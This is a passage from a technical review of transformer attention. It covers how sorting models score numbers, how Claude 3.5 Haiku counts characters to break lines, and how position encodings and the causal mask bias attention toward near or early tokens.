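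The causal model did worse even though it could also read the numbers it had already written. Qi and Zhong suggest that this extra information steered training toward a poor method. The table for finding the next larger number is easy to start learning but hard to adapt to repeats. It appeared early in training and then partly disappeared, leaving nearly uniform scores among the numbers 0 to 4 and a triangular pattern among 5 to 9. The bidirectional model could not learn that method because its query does not contain the last number written. To test the idea, they trained a causal model whose query vector did not depend on that number. The loss fell from 0.015 to about 0.0003, and the accuracy rose to 100%.

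### Close numbers and longer lists

A model can sort perfectly at its training length without learning a reliable order. Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer models, with MLPs and one head per layer, to sort 16 different numbers without position information. Some models ended up using only the first attention layer and others used both, depending on their random initial weights. Both kinds sorted random lists of 16 perfectly, but those that used one layer failed on runs of consecutive numbers and on longer lists.

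The two failures are related because longer lists contain more pairs of close numbers, which need finer distinctions between scores. If a list holds K different numbers from 1 to N, the average gap is (N + 1) / (K + 1). For numbers up to 256, that is about 15 with 16 numbers and about 2 with 128. In a model with 512 numbers, the first layer's scores for the query 250 form a noisy curve, and close neighbours can easily end up in the wrong order.

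In models that use both layers, the first layer's output can give the second an approximate upper limit, so the second mainly has to order the numbers between the current one and that limit. At typical gaps, the second layer's top key was correct about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first layer. One-layer models sorted long lists correctly with two heads but not with one, so a head that seems superfluous at the training length may still be useful on longer lists.

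### A learned order or memorised pairs

A table could show the right pattern because the model has learned an order, or because it has stored a separate score for each pair. The models of Urdshals and Urdshals could store a separate score for each pair, because their table has 52 rows and columns, and a head with 48 dimensions can produce almost any table of that size.

The training data also cover the table very unevenly. By a simple count, 20 and 21 should be neighbours in about 5,300 of the 150,000 sorted lists, 20 and 40 in about 70, and 20 and 50 in one or two. The learned scores reflect this. Urdshals and Urdshals split the relevant part of the standard model's table into nine regions. The five that border the diagonal cover 99.1% of training cases, and in all five the scores decline with distance, as they should. In two of the four outer regions the scores rise with distance, and in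 another they are almost flat. If the model had learned a general rule of order, the scores would decline in these regions too.

Qi and Zhong found a similar exception. With ten different numbers from 0 to 14, neighbours in the sorted list can be at most 6 apart, and only nine of the 3,003 sorted sequences contain a gap of 6. Their model's scores are wrong for this gap, since a query attends more to its own number than to the number 6 above it. The model still sorts all nine correctly, probably because it saw them all in training. Retraining it without those nine would test this explanation.

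A smooth table would be weaker evidence of a learned order than it seems, because every pair with the same gap is equally common in randomly drawn lists, so a model that learned each pair separately could also end up with similar scores along each diagonal. Accuracy is also a poor guide to smoothness. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model for a Simple Sorting Task*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to sort lists by swapping neighbours. The order of the attention scores matched the order of the numbers more closely as embeddings grew to about 30 dimensions, well beyond the size at which accuracy stopped improving.

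A more informative test would keep every number in training but hold out certain pairs. If a model had never had to choose 23 after 20 in training, but had learned how each relates to other numbers, a correct answer would be evidence of a shared order. Leaving a number out of training altogether would not be a fair test, because its embedding would never be trained and the model couldn't know where the number belongs.

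Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, ran a test of this kind on one-layer models that output which of two items ranks higher. Singh trained them only on pairs of neighbours in a hidden order and tested them only on more distant pairs. The models generalised to these pairs. With 15 items, an item's position along the main direction of the embeddings had a correlation of 0.96 with its rank. Generalisation required weight decay and faded with further training. Singh proves that, if a model reads the comparison off one fixed direction, the smallest embeddings that separate all neighbours by a set margin lie on a line in the right order. Because these models output the comparison itself, the result shows that an order can emerge from pairs, but not that a sorting model's query-key table contains one.

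Models don't always generalise this way. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025), models that had to learn the order from examples in their input were trained only on neighbours. They memorised those pairs and could not infer the others. A model may also memorise some pairs and infer others. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) studies a ranking with one deliberate exception, which a model has to memorise while still inferring the remaining pairs.

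Another test replaces the learned table with a simple rule. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) write out a small model's query-key tables, swap them for rules such as "key equals query" where possible, and check that the simplified program gives the same answers on at least 90% of inputs. For a sorter, the rule would give low scores to keys at or below the query and steadily declining scores to keys above it. If the answers stayed the same, the rule would be enough to explain the sorting. Any lists on which the answers changed would point to the entries where the learned table differs from the rule.

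## Comparing two counts to detect the end of a line

Researchers trained the sorting models only to compare numbers. A language model trained on ordinary text can also learn to compare two quantities in its attention scores, and the clearest known case is Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how this model breaks lines in text with a fixed maximum width, such as old emails, source code and court rulings.

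In one example, lines are limited to 50 characters. The last line has 42 characters and stops just before the name of a chemical element. If the element is tin, the word and the space before it bring the line to 46 characters, so the model writes the word. If it is aluminum, the line would be 51 characters long, so the model starts a new line first. The limit never appears in the text, and the model receives tokens rather than characters. It has to estimate the line width from earlier lines, count the characters on the current line, work out how many are left, and compare that with the length of the next word.

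Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

### A count stored as a curve

The character count at a token is the number of characters since the last line break. A linear probe, which is a linear model trained to read a quantity out of a network's activations, predicts this count from the residual stream after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, meaning it accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the count. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual-stream vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and needed six dimensions, rather than a single magnitude direction, to capture 95% of the variance among the averages. The averages lie on a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three of these dimensions.

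The two results are compatible because a linear probe needs only one direction along which the curve rises steadily, just as a climber's height is enough to work out which step they are on in a spiral staircase. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found almost exactly this shape in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Two dimensions rotate as the count grows, and a third rises almost steadily. A high R² therefore shows that the count can be read along a line, but not that the model reads it that way.

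The count is also less precise than it may seem from the R² of 0.985. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would be about 5 characters, which is the difference in length between "tin" and "aluminum" in the example. Gurnee and colleagues measured the same error with a second set of probes, trained to pick out the exact count. The representation becomes more precise over the next few layers.

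Several attention heads build the curve together. One head in the first layer attends to the last line break for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. While it attends to the break, it writes an estimate of 5 to 20 characters. After that, its default estimate is about 40, which it raises if the recent tokens are longer than average and lowers if they are shorter. Other heads switch at different points. The outputs of each first-layer head lie almost on a straight line, but the sum across heads is curved. The five main heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

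### Rotating one curve onto another

The model stores the width of each completed line on a similar curve, at the newline token that ended the line. A head can then compare this width with the count so far, because the query at the current token contains the count and the key at the newline contains the width. Gurnee and colleagues call heads that do this "boundary heads".

Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to find a direction in the residual stream for every count and every width. They measured the cosine similarity between these directions, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Before the head acts, each count's direction is most similar to that of the equal width, but the similarity is only about 0.25. After they multiplied the count directions by the head's query matrix and the width directions by its key matrix, the similarity peaked at about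 1, at widths slightly larger than the count. The matrices of a randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

A simplified version with a single circle shows how this works. Place count i at an angle of 2.4i degrees, so that 150 characters make one full turn, and place width k at 2.4k degrees. The dot product of the two is cos(2.4°·(i − k)), which is highest when the count equals the width. If the query matrix turns every count by another 12 degrees, the dot product becomes

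cos(2.4°·(i − k + 5)),

which is highest when the width is 5 more than the count. The same rotation works for every width. With a limit of 50 the score peaks at 45 characters, and with a limit of 80 it peaks at 75. The head does not need a separate rule for each width.

A single circle gives only a broad peak. Ten characters away from the best match, the cosine is still 0.91. A second circle that turns five times as fast has a cosine of −0.5 at that distance, so the average of the two is about 0.2 and the peak is much narrower. Thirty characters away, however, the fast circle has made a full turn and the average rises to 0.65.

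The similarities in Claude 3.5 Haiku also fall, rise and fall again as distance increases, a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Softmax limits the effect by giving the lower peaks much less attention than the main one. The model's curve is close to one built from exact circles. Circular components explain at most 10% less of its variance than the best possible set of the same size.

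In the sorting models, the number in the list that gets the most attention is the answer. In a boundary head, the useful information is how much attention the newline gets relative to all the other tokens in the text. As the line approaches its limit, the newline's score rises and more of the head's output comes from that token. Later parts of the model can use this output as a signal that the line is nearly full. On real text, attention to the newline varied with the number of characters remaining, as expected from the head's weights.

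### Why several heads are needed

A boundary head's response peaks at a certain distance from the end of the line and falls off on both sides, so two different distances can produce the same response. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model with only the first of these heads could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. The difference matters because "aluminum" fits in 17 characters but not in 5.

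The model has three boundary heads in the same layer, each with a different offset. The output of the first changes most between 0 and 10 remaining characters and again between 15 and 20. The second changes most between 10 and 20, and the third between 5 and 15. Distances that produce similar outputs from one head can therefore produce different outputs from another. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the sum of the three outputs traces a two-dimensional curve on which the distances are evenly spaced. Similar groups of about three heads appear at several layers.

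A single head cannot add much curvature of its own, because it only averages what it reads and applies a fixed linear map. After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted there would be others.

### Why one dimension would not be enough

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why the model does not store each count as a single number. One is that multiplying two single numbers gives a score that keeps growing with the count and has no peak near the limit.

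Storing counts along one direction would also create a problem with resolution, because neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart to stand out from the noise. With equal steps, the vector for 150 would then be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and such large differences in length cause problems elsewhere in a transformer.

Normalisation makes this worse, because it leaves only a vector's direction to tell counts apart. Suppose each character adds 1 along the count direction, and the rest of the vector is perpendicular to it with a constant length of 50. Going from 1 character to 2 would turn the vector by about 1.1 degrees, but going from 149 to 150 would turn it by only about 0.11 degrees, so the model would have about a tenth of the angle to tell long lines apart.

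At the other extreme, the model could give every count its own dimension, but that would use 150 dimensions and, according to Gurnee and colleagues, would work poorly with noisy estimates. A curve that bends through six dimensions is a compromise. Its points can all lie at similar distances from the origin, and counts that differ by more than a few characters can point in clearly different directions. The number of characters remaining covers a smaller range, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance.

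A simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions tested whether such curves are an efficient way to pack many values into few dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same ringing as the model's. But efficient packing does not fully explain the shape. A boundary head also needs a linear map that moves each count's point on the curve to the point for a slightly larger count. Such a map exists for the model's curve but generally not for the simulated ones.

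Patterns in the training text may help explain why the curve can slide along itself. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this kind of regularity produces circles and smooth curves in word-embedding models. Line breaks have a similar regularity, because they depend on the distance to the limit, whether the limit is 50 or 80. However, the paper's examples are months, years and the locations of cities, not character counts.

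### Changing the counts inside the model

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the curve. When they removed the curve's dimensions from the residual stream at a single early layer, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break.

The researchers then changed the character count in the aluminum example. At the last two tokens, in three neighbouring early layers, they subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average vector for a different count. This was enough to make the model break the line or keep going, even when they restricted the change to the six dimensions of the curve.

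The same kinds of experiment worked for the number of characters remaining, which the boundary heads help compute. Removing the two dimensions that represent this number again had a large effect only before line breaks. Replacing its estimated value at the last token made a line break more or less likely.

These experiments change the comparison's inputs and outputs, but not the rotation between them. The evidence for the rotation is that each head's weights predicted where its attention would peak on real text. This evidence is strong, but an experiment that changed a head's offset and moved the line break accordingly would be more direct.

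### Inputs that disrupt the count

If the model measures lines by attending to line breaks, then text that draws this attention elsewhere should cause mistakes. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such text by checking what else the counting heads attend to. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the characters @@. These characters appear in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file. In a diff, it can make sense to start counting from a point other than the line break.

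Inserting @@ into the aluminum example disrupted the prediction of a line break, even though the length of the line stayed the same. The heads now attended to the @@ as well as to the previous newline. To see whether any odd insertion would do the same, Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character sequences. Most lowered the probability of a line break somewhat from its original 0.79, but a line break usually remained the top prediction. A few had a much larger effect, and most of these, like @@, were symbols used in code or as delimiters. Sequences that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

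The effect also appears when the model is asked directly which of two pieces of text is shorter. If one of them contains @@ and the part after it is longer than the other piece, the model picks the other piece, as expected if it starts counting at the @@. The mistake therefore seems to arise when the model measures the lengths, before the boundary heads compare them.

### Similar curves and heads in other models

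Two later studies looked for the curve in models with public weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports large differences between model families. GPT-2 models predicted 12% to 20% of line breaks correctly, compared with 71% to 78% for Google's Gemma 2 models. Size does not explain the gap, because the largest GPT-2 reached 19.7% while the smaller Pythia-410m reached 63.8%. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more.

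The R² of the best linear probe for each model ranged from 0.36 for GPT-2 to 0.87 for Gemma-2-9B. In all the models except GPT-2, three dimensions captured at least 94% of the variance, so the six dimensions found in Claude 3.5 Haiku are not always required. However, T-Tech used only lines of 150 characters, while Gurnee and colleagues mixed many widths.

Todd and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses its curve. Removing the curve's three main dimensions made the model break lines in the wrong places much more often, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. They also trained a small add-on to bring the curve closer to a perfect helix, without training it on the model's output. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. But copying only the improved helix into the original model reduced the error just to 12.9, so most of the gain came from other changes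 that the training caused. Neither study examined whether attention heads compare the count with the line width.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, did find such a comparison in another model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model to write sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt. One responds most strongly early in the sentence, another from the middle onwards and the third just before the end.

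The same heads also work when the text only implies a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length, followed by a third that it had to end at the same length. The mark that closes each string stores the string's length, much as a newline stores the width of a line. In prompts with strings of 30 to 50 characters, they replaced the activations at the closing marks with those from prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

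For two of the three heads, the query at a given position in the string is most similar to the key for a string of that length. The third head's queries match keys for somewhat longer strings, so it responds earlier. This model computes one set of keys for every eight heads, and these three heads share the same set, so the differences between the heads must come from their query matrices.

These heads are also active near the end of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and cells in text tables. For most of these cases, the evidence shows only that the heads are active, not that the model depends on them. Even so, comparing a position with a target length is not unique to line breaks or to one model.

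### Detecting a gap rather than testing which number is greater

A boundary head detects when the count is a certain distance below the width, rather than testing whether one is greater than the other. If a line ran 20 characters past its limit, a greater-than test would still give a positive result, but the head's score would have fallen. Such lines are rare in properly wrapped text, so the model gets little training in handling them.

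The model must also make a greater-than comparison to decide whether the next word fits, but it does this later and differently. About 90% of the way through its layers, it stores the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary through the combined space then separates words that fit from words that do not. On real text, a classifier based on this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By then both quantities are at the same position, so an MLP could compare them without using attention scores.

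Several parts of the line-break mechanism remain unexplained. A text usually has many earlier lines of slightly different lengths, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the model uses the longest length, averages the recent ones or does something else. They also did not study how the model handles uncertain counts, documents whose width changes, or words made of several tokens.

In this task, the model computes the counts rather than reading them as numbers in the text. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares written numbers along straight directions, even though it also represents them on a curve.

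## How position terms favour near or early tokens

The scores in the earlier examples depended mostly on what the query and the key contained, such as a number in a list or a character count. Scores also depend on the positions of the two tokens, and the model's designers largely determine how when they choose a position scheme. One common scheme gives recent tokens an advantage whatever the model learns, while others only allow a head to learn such a preference. Early tokens gain an advantage from different causes, including the causal mask.

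### Learned position vectors

GPT-2 and GPT-3 learn their position vectors during training. In the first layer, these vectors produce the position-position term described earlier,

pᵢᵀ M pⱼ,

which amounts to a table with one score for every pair of positions. Training can make the scores in a row peak at the previous position, at the first position or somewhere in between. Learned vectors therefore permit a preference for recent tokens but do not impose one. They do not even guarantee that a head treats equal distances alike. A high score for position 57 at position 58 does not imply a high score for position 58 at position 59. As Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) point out in *Train Short, Test Long*, these models also have no vectors for positions beyond the longest text they saw in training.

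Google's T5 model learns one number for each distance between tokens, or for a range of distances when tokens are far apart, and adds that number to the score instead of using position vectors. Token pairs at the same distance get the same adjustment, but the learned numbers could still favour distant tokens.

### A fixed penalty for distance

With ALiBi, the distance penalty that Press and colleagues proposed, the score is

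score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ − m(i − j).

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the query and key, and m is a slope fixed for each head before training. A model with eight heads per layer uses the slopes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256.

Suppose two keys match the query equally well, but one is r tokens further back. The farther key gets exp(−mr) times the attention of the nearer one, by the gap-to-ratio rule. Ten extra tokens reduce its attention to about 1/148 of the nearer key's when the slope m is 1/2, but only by about 4% when m is 1/256. A linear penalty on the scores becomes an exponential decay in the weights. This decay matches the shape of forgetting in some models of human memory, according to *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024).

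ALiBi therefore favours recent tokens unless a more distant one is a better match. At a slope of 1/2, a key 20 tokens further back needs a dot product more than 10 higher to get the higher score. At 1/256, the difference needed is only about 0.08, so the head can still attend to distant tokens in a long text. Press and colleagues also tried learning the slopes during training, but the resulting models performed less well on texts longer than those in training.

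Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, a study of recommendation systems built on transformers, calculate how the strength of such a term affects attention. Multiply the position term by a strength α, and let S be the share of attention that goes to a group of near tokens. Then

dS/dα = S(1 − S)(b_near − b_far),

where b_near and b_far are the average position terms of the near and far tokens, weighted by attention. With ALiBi, b_near is always higher, so a stronger position term always moves attention towards near tokens. The effect is largest when the two groups have similar shares, and it almost vanishes when one group already has nearly all the attention.

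### Rotary encoding as a sum of cosines

Llama 3 and Gemma use rotary position encoding, which groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. The model rotates the arrow of a query at position i by i·g and the matching arrow of a key at position j by j·g, where g is a fixed angle called the pair's frequency. The angle between the two arrows therefore changes by (i − j)·g, which depends only on the distance between the two tokens.

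The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Adding up all the pairs gives the score at distance r = i − j:

score(r) = Σ Aₖ cos(gₖr − ψₖ), summed over the pairs k.

Aₖ is the product of the two arrows' lengths, and ψₖ is how far the key's arrow is ahead of the query's before the rotation. Both depend on the tokens' content, while the designers fix gₖ. Each pair contributes most at a distance of ψₖ/gₖ, and again each time the extra distance adds a full turn.

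The standard frequency for pair k is gₖ = 10,000^(−2(k−1)/d), where d is the number of entries in each query and key. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian, or about 57 degrees, per token and completes a full turn in just over six tokens. The slowest pair turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token and takes more than 50,000 tokens to complete a full turn.

Consider an invented head with only two pairs, which have frequencies of 1 and 0.1. Both have A = 4 and peak at the previous token, so

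score(r) = 4 cos(r − 1) + 4 cos(0.1(r − 1)).

| Distance | Fast pair | Slow pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.16 | 3.98 | 6.14 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 3.98 | 6.14 |
| 4 | −3.96 | 3.82 | −0.14 |
| 7 | 3.84 | 3.30 | 7.14 |
| 32 | 3.66 | −4.00 | −0.34 |
| 64 | 3.94 | 4.00 | 7.94 |

The score peaks at distance 1 as intended, but it peaks again at distance 7, where the fast pair has almost completed a turn. At distance 64, the fast pair has made ten turns and the slow pair one, so both are nearly back where they started. A token 64 back therefore gets about 94% as much attention as the previous token if the two have the same content. The circular codes for character counts produced extra peaks in the same way.

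### The dispute over decay

Papers often describe rotary scores as decaying with distance. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026), for example, says that the choice of frequencies enables this decay. The claim goes back to the paper by Su and colleagues that introduced rotary encoding. Their argument starts from a query and key whose arrows point the same way in every pair, so every ψₖ is zero and every cosine is 1 at distance zero. As the distance grows, the arrows move out of alignment in the fast pairs first and then in the slower ones, so positive and negative cosines increasingly cancel. With 64 pairs of equal size and the standard frequencies, the average cosine falls from 1 at distance zero to 0.67 at distance 10, 0.48 at distance 100 and 0.16 at distance 1,000.

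*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) shows that this sum of cosines measures how much higher, on average, a key that is nearly a copy of the query scores than a random key. This advantage shrinks with distance. With a very small base instead of 10,000, it can become negative, so that random keys outscore similar ones.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Round and Round We Go!* that decay is unlikely to be the main reason rotary encoding works. The usual argument for decay assumes that the query and key are aligned from the start. If they are not, rotation can align them as the distance grows, which raises the score. They prove that for any query and any distance r there is a key whose score is highest at exactly that distance. Setting every ψₖ to gₖr gives such a key, because all the cosines then reach 1 together.

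They also prove that if the entries of the query and key are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance. Their proof implies that the whole distribution of scores is the same at distance 1,000 as at distance 1, because rotating such a random vector gives another with the same distribution.

Han and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing two identical keys at distances r and s. Their scores differ by

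Σ Aₖ[cos(gₖr − ψₖ) − cos(gₖs − ψₖ)].

The sign depends on the lengths and angles as well as the distances, so the general form has no fixed preference for recent or early tokens. Han and colleagues find a preference for near tokens in the special case where every ψₖ is zero and no pair in use makes more than a quarter turn over the whole text. The fastest pair makes a quarter turn in less than two tokens, but a pair with a frequency of 1/10,000 takes about 15,700 tokens, so the special case can apply to a head that relies on slow pairs.

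*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single slowly rotating pair of dimensions makes attention decay with distance if the query and key start out nearly aligned. But this preference for near tokens is weak. If the pair's amplitude A is 10 and its frequency is 1/10,000, a distance of 1,000 tokens lowers the score by only 0.05, compared with 3.9 for ALiBi's gentlest slope.

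The two sides are mostly describing different cases. Scores do decay with distance for keys that are already aligned with the query, which may include many matches by content. This decay is not a property of rotary heads in general, so a rotary head can favour recent tokens but does not have to.

A training experiment also provides evidence against long-range decay being the main benefit of rotation. Barbero and colleagues trained models with the two-billion-parameter Gemma design and stopped rotating the slowest quarter of the pairs, which removes their contribution to any decay. On Wikipedia, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly from 4.463 with full rotation to 4.441. On a second dataset it hardly changed. Removing all rotation raised perplexity on Wikipedia to 4.859, so rotating the faster pairs does help. The texts were only about 8,000 tokens long, and the benefit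 might differ in much longer ones.

Models with rotary encoding can still favour recent text. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, tested Llama-7B and GPT-J on classifying sentences after a few labelled examples, a task in which models tend to favour the labels of the latest examples. Removing the effect of position from the most important heads reduced this bias by 17%, so position terms in those heads explain only part of it. Yu and Ananiadou suspect that position also affects what earlier layers pass on.

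### Heads that attend at a fixed distance

Barbero and colleagues examined which frequencies Gemma 7B uses and found that, of the 128 pairs in each head, the slow ones have the longest arrows on average. The exceptions include two heads in the first layer that rely on the fastest pairs. In one, called a diagonal head, each token attends to itself, and in the other, to the token before it. The last layer also has a diagonal head. Llama 3.1 8B also generally relies more on slow pairs, and it too has a diagonal head that uses fast ones.

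Fast pairs suit these heads because their contribution changes sharply from one token to the next. The fastest pair's cosine drops from 1 at its peak to 0.54 one token away, while the slowest pair's drops by about five billionths.

To test how closely the heads follow this design, Barbero and colleagues compared each score with its upper limit, the length of the query times the length of the key. In the first-layer diagonal head, one token's score for itself was 383 out of a possible 484, and its score for the previous token was 82. The previous-token head followed the design less closely. One token's score for the previous token was 35 out of a possible 79, and its score for itself was 5.

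Barbero and colleagues also prove that a head with no position information cannot produce either pattern. In a text with a start marker followed by the same word twice, both copies of the word have the same key, so they get the same score and neither can get more than half the attention. The proof applies to a head on its own, as in the first layer. A later head might receive position information from earlier layers even without an explicit encoding.

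With rotary encoding, a head can produce a diagonal pattern by using one fixed vector for all queries and keys. Turning every key ahead by one step moves the peak to the previous token. Longer vectors make the peak as sharp as desired within a text of fixed length, because a nonzero whole number of radians never equals a whole number of turns.

After 44 tokens, the fastest pair returns to within 0.02 radians of its starting angle. If a head used only this pair, A would have to be about 19,000 for the previous token to score 3 higher than an identical token 45 places back. In one of Gemma's diagonal heads, no arrow is longer than 10, so A can be at most 100. Real heads must therefore combine several frequencies to suppress the repeated peaks.

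Attention heads can target any distance in theory, but trained models do not necessarily do so. Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for fixed-distance heads in the language model Qwen3-4B as background for *Chimera*, an image and video generator. On a text of 1,024 tokens, the best previous-token head gave its highest weight to the previous token for 98.5% of queries. The head's fastest-turning pair set the position of the peak, while its largest pairs turned so slowly that they added nearly the same amount to the score at every distance.

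Ge and colleagues then searched all the heads for ones that target other distances. The best head for distance 2 hit its target for 56% of queries, while the best head for distance 10 did so for only 7%. They conclude that selection by position works almost entirely over short ranges. The mathematics allows a peak at distance 10, so one explanation is that attending exactly ten tokens back rarely helps to predict ordinary text. Results from one model and one text cannot rule out that such heads are also hard to learn.

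A head that searches by content may need to find a token anywhere in a long document. At long distances, a fast-rotating pair of dimensions could have turned to any angle. According to *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025), these pairs cannot reliably raise the score of a distant match, so heads that need such matches may leave them unused.

### Slow pairs that hold down distant scores

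In some heads, slow pairs suppress the extra peaks of faster ones. Jonasson (2025) calls these slow pairs rotary offset features in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*. Their contribution to the score is higher at distance zero than at any other distance within the context window, the longest text the model is built to read.

To do this, a pair must complete less than one full turn over the window, and its starting angle ψ must exceed π + Ng/2, where N is the number of tokens in the window and g is the pair's frequency. The contribution then starts below its maximum, falls towards its minimum and may rise again, but does not return to its starting value within the window.

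Suppose we add such a pair to the two-frequency example, with a frequency of 0.01, A = 8 and ψ = 4.5. Its contribution stays below its starting value for about 270 tokens. It adds −1.8 at distance 1, −2.2 at distance 7 and −6.0 at distance 64, which brings the scores to 6.2, 4.9 and 1.9. The previous token now gets about 75 times the attention of an identical token 64 places back, whereas before they were almost equal. The peak at distance 7 is harder to remove because the contribution of such a slow pair barely changes over six tokens.

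Jonasson found this arrangement in a head of Phi-1, a small language model from Microsoft with a window of 2,048 tokens. The head attends mainly to the latest few tokens. Its largest slow pair starts at about −35, before the usual division by 8, and makes less than half a turn over the window. This pair lowers the scores of the nearest 50 tokens by similar amounts, so leaving it out hardly changes the pattern among them. Without it, though, the other pairs would sometimes line up again at longer distances and draw attention to tokens there.

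Similar pairs appear in Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Only about 30% of the pairs in the three models turn slowly enough to qualify, but these include at least 92% of the pairs with unusually long keys. Rotary models thus seem to often learn a preference for near tokens, even though the encoding does not require it.

### How the causal mask favours early tokens

The causal mask gives early tokens an advantage that builds up over several layers, although it does not raise their scores within a single layer.

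Suppose a text has four tokens and every score is equal, so each position attends equally to itself and everything before it. After one layer, the last position has taken 25% of its content from each token. In the second layer, it reads from positions that have already mixed in earlier tokens. The first position contains only the first token, the second is half made up of it, and so on. The first token's share at the last position is now

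¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) ≈ 52%,

while the last token's own share has dropped to 6%. A third layer raises the first token's share to 72%.

Wu and colleagues prove that in a model made only of attention layers, this share approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of the text. Softmax never gives a token exactly zero weight, so every layer passes on some content from the start of the text. The proof assumes that the weights stay within fixed limits.

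A distance penalty works against this. A model with t + 1 layers has more routes for content to travel x tokens when x is large, but each token of distance multiplies the weight by exp(−m). Wu and colleagues estimate that the two effects balance at a distance of about

x = t / (eᵐ − 1),

where influence is greatest. If every head in a 12-layer model had a slope of 1/2, the peak would be about 17 tokens back. With a slope of 1/16, it would be about 171 tokens back. These figures are rough because the theory determines the influence only up to constant factors. They show that adding layers shifts influence towards the start, even though every individual head favours recent tokens.

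Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only models to find an item in a list and report its label, with the right item equally likely to appear at any position. Deeper models did better when the item came early, whichever position scheme they used. A distance penalty like ALiBi's reduced this advantage much more than rotary encoding did.

When the right item was always first or last in the training data, models with rotary encoding or fixed position vectors learned to favour both ends. Models with only a causal mask learned to favour only the start.

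The theory leaves out the residual stream, which keeps each position's earlier content. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes it. If each layer in the four-token example keeps half of a position's content and takes the other half from attention, the four tokens' shares at the last position after two layers are 26%, 19%, 16% and 39%. The first and last tokens now have more influence than the middle two. This resembles the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models make less use of information from the middle of a long text.

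Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that the first token dominates completely only if the sum of the attention shares over infinitely many layers is infinite. Real models have a finite number of layers, so their behaviour depends on how strongly each layer mixes the tokens. The researchers estimated this mixing strength from the activations of several pretrained models and compared each token's predicted influence with its measured influence. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average error was 85% lower than with the attention-only theory. The method reproduced the measured pattern closely, although it does not model the MLPs directly.

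The causal mask can affect attention scores in later layers as well as a token's influence over many layers, which is a separate quantity. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) identifies entries in the residual stream that rise or fall steadily with position. Changing the causal mask in early layers altered position-related attention in later ones, which suggests that the mask helps create a position signal that later queries and keys can use.

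### Attention that collects on the first token

In many language models, heads give a large share of their attention to the first token even when it has little to do with the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Wu and colleagues connect sinks to the causal mask, since the first token is the only one that every position can read, directly or through other tokens. This fits an earlier finding that when each token can read only a limited number of previous tokens, the sink is still the first token of the whole text, not the first one within that range.

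The mask explains why the first token is a convenient place for a sink, but a head still has to give it a high score. For example, Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B that attends to an apostrophe if one comes immediately before the current token, and otherwise to the marker that starts the text. The start marker scores about 2, an apostrophe in the right place about 7, and other tokens between 0 and −12. When the apostrophe is there, the gap of 5 gives it about 148 times the attention of the start marker.

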